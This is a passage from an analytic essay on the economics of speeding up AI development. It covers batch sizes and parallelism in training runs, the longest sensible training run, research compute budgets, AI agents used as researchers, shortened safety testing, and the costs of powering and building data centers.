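McCandlish and colleagues admitted that their derivation rested on many unfounded assumptions, but they tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language and video games. A simple measure of the noise in each batch predicted the largest useful batch size, though only to the nearest order of magnitude. With an error that large, a company that meant to train at the critical batch size could train at ten times that size and use 11 times the minimum computation instead of twice. Companies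 can reduce this risk by trying several batch sizes in small runs first.

### Do bigger runs allow bigger batches?

Larger models have larger critical batch sizes, but mainly because they are trained on more data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters. When they increased model size and training data together, the critical batch size grew roughly as the 0.47 power of model size. When they kept the data fixed, the exponent was only 0.087. The critical batch size also changed when they trained a model of one size on different amounts of data, which suggests that data is the cause. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different formula, in which the relation between batch size and the number of steps depends on the amount of data and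 hardly at all on model size.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the 2024 result as a rule of thumb:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training data)^0.47

with both quantities in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The rule gives batches of about 10 million tokens for a run on a trillion tokens, which would take about 100,000 steps. For ten trillion tokens it gives batches of about 30 million and about 340,000 steps. So a run on ten times the data needs 3.4 times as many steps to stay equally efficient, and if each step takes as long as before, it also lasts 3.4 times as long. These are large extrapolations from small models.

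"Critical batch size" is also defined in more than one way. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues defined it as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict, and so uses 20 percent more data. Under the 2018 relation, a run that uses 20 percent more than the minimum computing takes six times the minimum number of steps, and its batches are only a fifth of that relation's critical size. A company that treats the 2024 threshold as the limit of useful speed would therefore stop while the elasticity was still around 0.2, when going faster would add little to the cost.

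Better methods can improve the tradeoff between time and cost. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is close to zero when training begins, then climbs quickly and levels off. A company can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. In that study, this approach trained a model with a billion parameters in 43 percent fewer steps, with slightly better results than the original run. Another improvement is Muon, a newer rule for turning each batch into changes to the parameters. *Muon* (2025) found that the rule needed 10 to 15 percent less data than AdamW, the standard one, and that this advantage held or grew as batches became larger. Muon therefore makes a run cheaper at any speed, and perhaps most of all at high speed.

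### Making each step quicker

A company can also speed up a run without enlarging its batches. It can split each layer's calculations among several chips, or give different layers to different chips and pass the data from one chip to the next.

When a model is divided into stages that work like an assembly line, chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. With P stages and each batch split into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, or 47 percent with eight stages and eight pieces. Splitting the batch into 56 pieces reduces this to 11 percent, but each chip then fetches its share of the model from memory more often. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that eliminates the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages.

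Moving data between chips is harder to avoid. As a company divides the same work among more chips, each chip does less calculating for every number it exchanges with the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that once communication becomes the bottleneck, the efficiency of the chips might fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of their number. Eight times as many chips would then each work half as efficiently, so the run would go four times as fast and cost twice as much. The elasticity of cost with respect to speed would be 0.5, making it cheaper to speed up a run by dividing the work more finely than by increasing the batch beyond its critical size.

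More recent simulations give similar or somewhat higher figures. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, modeled runs on Nvidia H100 chips at a fixed batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using eight times as many chips made the run 2.7 times as fast, so it cost about three times as much and the elasticity was about 1.1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, splitting the work across eight times as many chips made the run 3.75 times as fast, an elasticity of about 0.6. Splitting that model further saved no more time.

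The limit comes from latency, the short delay before a chip can begin a calculation or a message can arrive. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine microseconds for each delay. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 delays per step, or 3.6 milliseconds, and adding chips cannot reduce that. At that speed, 340,000 steps would take only about 20 minutes. Speeding up current runs makes them less efficient long before they reach this limit.

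The larger a training run is, the less a company can shorten it before its chips become less efficient. For runs lasting three months, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to begin falling at around 10^28 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and estimated that runs above 10^31 FLOP would be impossible. The size of the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so halving the duration cuts the size to a quarter. By that rule, a company could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days without a noticeable loss of efficiency.

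The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is a twentieth of the three-month limit, though the limit could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The limit depends on the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows more slowly than the 2024 experiments found. Using the faster growth would roughly double the limit.

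These calculations leave out the cost of hardware failures. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, and any failure stops the whole run for ten minutes. With 10,000 chips, a failure occurs every five hours and the run loses about 3 percent of its time. With 100,000 chips, a failure occurs every half hour of work and the run loses a quarter of its time. Spare chips and frequent saving shorten the stops, but the company has to pay for both.

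### When extra chips make the model worse

The 2018 relation assumes that fresh data never run out. As new data become scarce, companies train repeatedly on the same text, and with too many repetitions the model begins to memorize it. Small batches seem to delay memorization, probably because of the same noise that makes them inefficient in ordinary training.

Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a billion tokens and recorded its loss, a measure of prediction error. After tuning, training with batches of 64 text sequences gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 3.12 for batches of 512. With a short deadline, a large batch on 64 chips still gave the best model, because it processed more text. With a deadline four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips gave a better model than a large batch on 64, and would have cost less.

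Min estimated, by extrapolation, that training a model with 70 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens of text to nearly the best possible result would take only about 6,100 chips but more than 22 years. Min calls this figure illustrative because it goes far beyond the models tested. No company would wait that long, so each would have to accept a worse model than its data allowed, just as finishing early lowered performance in Pickar and Franck's toy project.

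### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

After a model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the answers, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The model therefore has to generate the training examples before each training step.

A model writes one token at a time, so extra chips mainly let it write more answers at once rather than finish a long answer much sooner. Suppose the longest answer in each batch has 50,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each training step then waits about 17 minutes for that answer, so 1,000 steps take more than 11 days, however many chips the company buys. Harder problems that need longer answers raise this minimum.

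A company can avoid some of the waiting by overlapping the two stages. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent did this by letting the model keep writing answers while training continued. The drawback is that a slightly older version of the model may have written part of an answer, much as a factory that starts production early may build from an old design.

Larger batches can save money as well as time here. Chips that write only a few answers at once spend much of their time fetching the model from memory, and each fetch could serve more answers. In one of the Tencent experiments, quadrupling the batch on the same chips made writing 2.29 times as fast. In another, larger batches cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29 percent, and the cost fell by the same proportion because the number of chips was fixed.

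The Tencent team got this saving only after adjusting how much each step changed the parameters. When they doubled the batch without that adjustment, the model needed 67 percent more answers to reach the target, and the run became slower. The model learned about equally well per answer with batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, but less well with batches of 2,048 or more.

### The longest sensible run

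A company could instead save on chips by using fewer of them for longer. Under the 2018 relation, this is always slightly cheaper, but *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* allows for a best batch size, below which a run starts to waste data. A long run also commits the company to the chips and methods it had at the start.

Epoch AI uses this to estimate the longest run worth doing. Suppose a company must finish on a fixed date and has a fixed amount to spend on chips. Starting earlier gives it more time to compute, but with worse chips and methods. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, the useful computing from a run of length T is proportional to

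T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch's central estimates are that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance as it did the year before. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the longest sensible run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

This length is more an upper limit than a target. A run half as long delivers 82 percent as much useful computing and frees the chips for the other half of the time, while a run twice as long delivers only 74 percent as much.

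Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses a limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from about fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. They could build larger clusters or spread a run over several, as the developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

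Companies may not actually plan their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past run lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but did not support its account of how researchers choose a length. It also concluded that two of the model's assumptions are false. Epoch itself thinks a company can add new chips during a run. If the company can also adopt better methods partway through, the penalty for starting early is smaller than the formula implies.

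### How fast do algorithms improve?

The longest sensible run depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. It is about 12 months if they become twice as efficient each year, the low end of Epoch's range, and less than six months if they become six times as efficient, the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) also estimates about a sixfold improvement each year.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are consistent with a high rate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the compute used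 in the largest known run, although some of these models were among the best available. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but it covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks if each chip worked at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. A company can therefore use better algorithms to make its runs shorter instead of larger, and the trend toward longer runs may not last until 2027.

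Estimates of the rate vary partly because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. It reduced the computing needed, compared with an older design, by a factor of six in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 in runs of 10^17. A company that waits a year and then trains at the same scale may therefore gain less than estimates based on the industry's growing runs suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distortion is small in AI companies' own estimates because they probably measure their progress every few months.

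*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, the longest sensible training run would be less than three months. But the paper measures how much less computing later models need to match earlier ones, and a critic objected that the result depends on a few early models that used computing very inefficiently. A leading company can't count on improving its own methods that fast.

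With Epoch's central figures, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in a year, so a company that trains now pays $75 million extra to have the model a year sooner. At a sixfold rate, the later run would cost about $12 million and the extra cost of training now would be $88 million. Waiting saves this much only if someone else pays for the research that improves the algorithms. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2018 work on batch sizes and later co-founded Anthropic, expects that research to speed up as AI does more of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, the extra cost of training now would grow.

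## Do more experiments, larger teams and shorter testing bring AI models out sooner?

AI companies use far more computing power for research than for the final training runs of the models they release. They test ideas, generate artificial training data, and train many models that the public never sees. An idea that improves a small model may fail in a large one, so companies test it at several sizes before using it in an expensive final run.

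Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same calculation for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

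| Company | Period | R&D computing ($ million) | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

The MiniMax share is uncertain, because about 40 percent of the company's training estimate comes from one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies, so a company that pays extra for a faster final run speeds up only a small part of its research.

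OpenAI's research budget has since grown and was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

### What has to happen in sequence

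A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, which is a case of parallel paths. Running them at once is especially wasteful when each result would have helped the company choose the next experiment.

Suppose a laboratory wants the fastest setting at which training stays stable. It has 1,000 settings ordered by speed, knows the slowest one works, and learns from each experiment only whether one setting is too fast. If it runs one experiment at a time, each result rules out half of the remaining settings.

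| Experiments per round | Rounds | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to three requires 17 extra experiments, while cutting it from two to one requires 937. The laboratory still has to wait for one experiment to finish, no matter how many chips it buys.

### The formula for parallel research

Economists usually summarize these losses in a single exponent. In a common version of the formula, the speed of research is proportional to

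effort^λ

where effort combines researchers and computing, and λ is at most 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call a λ below 1 a parallelization penalty.

If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to go twice as fast. It pays for four times as much work per month for half as many months, so the project costs twice as much. For any λ, the time-cost elasticity is (1 − λ)/λ.

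| λ | Speed after doubling effort | Effort needed to double speed | Cost of finishing in half the time | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 1.0× | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6× | 2.7× | 1.3× | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 4.0× | 2.0× | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.3× | 8.0× | 4.0× | 2 |

The usual industrial range of one to two corresponds to a λ between one-half and one-third. Davidson's model of AI takeoff uses a λ of 0.7 for research labor, which would make haste much cheaper in AI research than it usually is in industry.

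There is little evidence for any particular estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecasting paper, complained that they found no justification for its estimate.

Past growth doesn't settle the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. That would happen if λ were 1 and past discoveries made new ones neither easier nor harder to find in absolute terms, or if λ were 0.5 and past discoveries made new ones moderately easier to find. If a company doubled its research effort today, its speed would double in the first case but rise by only 41 percent in the second.

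The formula also has no minimum time. With λ at 0.5, a company could finish a ten-year project in about four months by multiplying its effort by 1,000, which is hard to believe if the experiments alone take months. The formula is safest to use for modest changes in effort.

### Are chips or researchers the bottleneck?

Combining researchers and computing into one quantity hides a dispute about whether one can replace the other. A larger team might choose its experiments better and so need fewer of them. But if every idea needs a large test, new researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

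Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and employees from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and a value above 1 means that researchers can largely replace computing.

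They estimated 2.58 when they counted raw computing. Because bigger models need bigger tests, they then counted how many experiments a company had enough computing to run at nearly the size of its largest models. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

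The answer depends on which version is right, and the data are too weak to show which. The sample has only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was one-third of training computing at every company in every year. That assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for the second estimate.

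The dispute was still open in late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Mansfield and Teece did something similar for factories and new products, and the answers here would also have the weakness of being hypothetical.

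### AI agents as researchers

An AI agent that designs better experiments can save time even when chips are scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research tasks. A human expert or an AI model chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them in every case. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of use on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours on the chip, the model would typically need about 17. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human's, including salary. The model was both faster and cheaper, which suggests a better time-cost curve, because it would also lower the cost of an unhurried project.

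The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

These gains may not carry over to a whole laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the time the chip was busy, which left out time spent thinking and writing code. The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, which much real research lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature.

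The experiment also took the research problem as given. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from AI agents with what researchers later published. The agents matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. An agent that tests ideas efficiently still wastes chip time if it tests the wrong ideas, and many copies of one model may well favor the same wrong ideas.

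Companies can also gain some of this efficiency by having a model think more. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning when it would otherwise have been idle. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with the chip, while the cost of a full attempt rose by 53 percent. If spending is even throughout an attempt, reaching a given score would take 28 percent less chip time and cost about 11 percent more. That added cost would be small for the time saved, but the confidence interval includes no saving in chip time.

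Workers' own reports are more favorable but harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a self-reported figure of about four times from Anthropic.

### A fast rewrite

A software rewrite is a clearer example of agents replacing staff. Anthropic acquired Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 agents at once. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

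At an assumed $250,000 per engineer, that year would have cost $750,000. This comparison relies on an Anthropic employee's estimate, and the $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and all work after the new code was merged. But the gap is so large that the rewrite was probably both faster and cheaper, which again suggests a shifted curve.

The agents on Bun still had coordination problems. Two minutes into the main translation, some were running commands that disrupted the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the code. Brooks's law should apply less to agents than to people, because new agents don't need months of training from colleagues. But someone still has to divide the work.

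The Bun project was also unusually easy to divide and check. Each new file had an old one to match, and the existing tests ran more than a million checks, whereas research rarely has a correct answer to copy.

Even here, release took much longer than writing the code. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, and Anthropic's Claude Code was using it by mid-June. But Willison (2026) noted that on July 19 it had still not reached an ordinary Bun release. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the rewrite took.

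### More code, few more releases

In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same gap across many developers. In their study, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

One explanation is the critical path. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If design, review and testing take as long as before, a company can make about 30 percent more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56 percent more. Developers may instead be writing more code for each release, or code that nobody needs, so the figures alone don't prove that review is the bottleneck.

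A firm could check whether its reviewers are keeping up by tracking the share of code changes it later reverses. If developers proposed twice as many changes and that share did not rise, the firm would have some evidence that it could handle more changes without a collapse in quality. But a change is reversed only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo it, so this measure can miss slow or hidden damage.

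### Shorter testing before release

A company can also release a model sooner by testing it for less time, which costs nothing at first. This improves the company's time-cost curve if the shorter tests find just as many problems. Otherwise, the company has traded some safety for speed, as NASA risked doing when it cut the number of Saturn V test flights.

OpenAI said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. During that time, it both changed and tested the model.

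In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some staff and outside groups for testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

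A public statement supports part of the complaint. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would get better performance from the model. This shows that one outside test was hurried, but it is little evidence of how long OpenAI's own staff had to test the model.

Automated tests can repeat known checks faster than people can, but it is harder to show that they find the same problems. The Bun rewrite passed every existing test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, yet users and developers still found 19 new faults. In one case, a necessary step ran in the debugging version but was missing from the release version. To show that a shorter testing procedure finds every problem the old one did, an AI company would need to run both on the same model and publish what each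 missed.

The company may test for too short a time if others would bear part of the damage its model could cause. Suppose that releasing a model a week earlier earns $10 million, and that a week of tests has a 2 percent chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. Skipping the tests then earns the company $10 million but causes an expected loss of $20 million. If the company would bear only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, so it still profits from skipping the tests.

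## What do AI companies pay to open data centers sooner?

More chips speed up research only once there is a building and electricity for them. In 2026 the five largest US cloud and AI infrastructure companies planned to spend $745 billion to $775 billion on buildings and equipment, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). Each said it would have spent more if construction times and equipment supplies had allowed.

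Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of opening a data center. Most of the wait times below come from Rabobank, but those for solar power and transformers come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

| What the site needs | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Building | 1 to 2 years |
| Grid connection | 3 to 7 years |
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 7 years |
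| Transformers and circuit breakers | often several years |
| Solar panels with batteries | about 2 years |
| Gas engines and small turbines | 1 to 2 years |
| Fuel cells | about 3 months |

A data center that depends on the grid waits longer for its connection than for construction, so paying builders to hurry doesn't open it sooner. If the company installs gas engines instead, power and construction take about equally long, and it has to speed up both to save more time.

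Large data centers took between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, Epoch AI found, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so these figures leave out any earlier wait for a grid connection.

Money can shorten some parts of that wait. Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its own substations in Memphis for $24 million each in 97 days, compared with the utility's 12 to 18 months. Even if the utility's substations had been free, xAI paid less than $3 million per substation for each month saved. But a new substation doesn't help if the grid lacks the power to supply it. One Ohio utility said in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 gigawatts of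 new data centers in its territory until late 2031.

A company can also accept limits on how much power it draws. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) estimates that this cuts the wait for first power to 12 to 18 months, compared with five to eight years for connections that need major grid upgrades. Some of the time saved comes from opening the site with only part of its power.

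### Colossus

xAI put its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, states that the first 100,000 or so Nvidia H100 chips were running in 122 days. (SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in February 2026.) The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, give a similar figure of 131 days. The table also uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), on the larger site that followed.

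| Stage | Construction began | Running by | Days | Power for computing (MW) | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 131 | 139 | 5.3 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 | 9.1 |
| Colossus 2, by mid-2026 | February 28, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 472 | 946 | 35.8 |

SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days, far fewer than Epoch's 233. The company probably started counting later, perhaps when it began installing equipment. It compares its speed with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on empty land, but both Colossus sites began with an existing building.

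Other companies also built quickly. According to Epoch AI, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s by June 2025, more than Colossus 1 had at the time.

SpaceX says Colossus 2 cost considerably less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks. Epoch's figures can't confirm this because they come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of both sites, which suggests that Epoch applies a standard rate. If SpaceX is right, reusing buildings made the project both faster and cheaper. A company that wasn't in a hurry would also benefit from reusing buildings, as long as it could find an empty factory or warehouse in the right place.

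The cost of opening sooner is easier to see in the power supply. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that utilities expected to take years to power xAI's first cluster, Colossus 1, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. The cluster now has 300 megawatts of grid power, and xAI has been removing the temporary generators.

Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026 and ran on about 59 temporary turbines with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts. In March, Mississippi regulators had approved 41 separate, permanent generators with almost the same capacity, so the company is paying for two power plants to supply one site. In April, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, or about 6 percent of the site's estimated cost. The premium is smaller than that if SpaceX can later sell the turbines or move them to another site.

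### The premium for on-site power

Estimates of the extra cost of on-site gas power differ widely. The table adds two sources to Rabobank's first report: the bank's follow-up, *The marathon*, and Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026).

| Estimate | On-site gas ($ per MWh) | Grid ($ per MWh) | Premium ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabobank, *The sprint* | 100–165 | 90–95 | 5–75 |
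| Rabobank, *The marathon*, gas engines over five years | 107 | 86 | 21 |
| Modo Energy, gas engines | 125 | 66 | 59 |

The cost of opening a data center sooner depends on how much spare capacity the site needs, how long it uses on-site generators and what the company would otherwise pay for grid power. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) shows why quoted generating costs can mislead. An efficient gas plant produces electricity for $47 per megawatt-hour, but supplying a complete site from it costs about $114 per megawatt-hour, including standby charges. None of the nine on-site technologies the paper compares was cheaper than the grid.

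Fuel cells cost more to buy than gas engines but arrive sooner. Rabobank puts the price of fuel cells at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt and that of engines at $1,700 to $2,000. At the midpoints, a gigawatt of fuel cells costs $1.65 billion more and arrives about 15 months earlier, so each month saved costs about $110 million. But manufacturers might not be able to supply a gigawatt that quickly, since fuel cells make up only 0.8 gigawatts of the on-site power that data center developers have announced.

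Solar power with batteries can also be built fairly quickly. For Texas, S&P Global (2026) estimated $130 per megawatt-hour for solar with batteries and $61 for an efficient gas plant. But the gas plant could take years longer, and a data center earns nothing in the meantime.

Newkirk and colleagues added the value of computing lost during construction to the cost of electricity. This made solar microgrids that supply direct current, which avoids some conversion losses, the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations, whereas they were rarely the cheapest without the adjustment. The share fell to 55 percent when the researchers assumed gas equipment would arrive sooner. A company that can get mobile turbines within months, as xAI did, has less reason to choose solar for its speed.

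### What is a month worth?

The premium is small compared with what a data center can earn. Modo Energy calculates that Microsoft's contract with the computing provider IREN is worth $9.7 million per megawatt per year, and another provider, Nebius, reports $20 million to $25 million in recent deals. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* gives as much as $10 billion to $12 billion a year for a gigawatt, or $10 million to $12 million per megawatt.

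The calculation below is for a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which draws 1.15 gigawatts including cooling and other losses. At Epoch's rate, the site costs $38 billion. Suppose $25 billion of that is for chips that last five years, and the company pays 7 percent interest.

| Value of opening a month sooner ($ billion) | At $9.7 billion a year | At $25 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
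| Revenue | 0.81 | 2.08 |
| Less grid electricity at $66 per MWh | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Value if the company has already bought everything** | **0.75** | **2.03** |
| Less a month of chip aging and interest | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Value if it could have bought everything a month later** | **0.11** | **1.39** |

Each month that a finished site goes without power, the company loses the full month's revenue, and the chips lose about $0.4 billion of their value because better ones keep appearing. They could lose value faster if chips keep improving at Epoch's estimated rate, or more slowly if a shortage keeps old chips in demand. A company that expects a late power connection can reduce the loss by ordering its chips later, so opening a month sooner is worth much less before it has committed to buying them.

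At Modo Energy's premium of $59 per megawatt-hour, on-site power costs this site an extra $50 million a month. If the company uses on-site power only until the grid connection arrives, it pays that $50 million for each month of earlier operation. This is worth paying even in the least favorable case in the table, where a month is worth $110 million.

On-site power may not be worth its premium if the company never connects to the grid, because the premium adds up to $8.9 billion over 15 years. If on-site power opened the site 18 months sooner, each month saved would cost about $500 million. That is still worthwhile for a company with idle chips, but not for one on the lower contract price that could have ordered its chips later. If the grid would have taken 42 months longer than on-site power, each month saved would cost about $210 million.

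These figures leave out staff, maintenance and taxes, and contract prices may fall as more sites open. They also assume the site would have customers from the first day.

### Overtime

Once electricity is no longer the longest wait, companies can use extra labor to open a data center sooner. Suppose the electrical work on a site takes 15 months at 40 hours a week and costs $1 billion. The contractor moves everyone to 60 hours and pays time and a half for the extra 20. If tired electricians get half as much done in an hour of overtime as in a normal hour, the work takes 12 months and costs $1.4 billion. Each month saved costs about $133 million. The cost rises 40% for a 20% cut in time, so the elasticity is 2, at the top of the usual industrial range.

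Higher wages mostly attract electricians from other sites, so they speed up one data center by delaying another. Until more people train as electricians, companies that all raise wages mainly raise one another's costs.

### Renting instead of building

A company can avoid construction by renting chips that are already running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to a filing quoted by Willison. Google then agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Robonomics' *SpaceX*.

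Epoch's estimated cost for Colossus 2 rose by $9.5 billion when xAI added a cluster of 110,000 chips. If Google's contract is for similar chips, its payments will exceed that cost in less than 11 months and reach about $30 billion over the full term. Google is paying nearly four times what owning the cluster might cost, which is about $240 million a month including electricity, assuming 7 percent interest and a five-year life.

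Some of the difference pays for flexibility. Google can cancel on 90 days' notice after December 2026, whereas an owner would be left with the chips. Robonomics notes that Google reportedly owned about 6 percent of SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so this may not have been an ordinary market price. But the price was about $11.50 per chip per hour, only a little above the $9 to $11 that other providers advertised for similar chips.

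### Reserving memory

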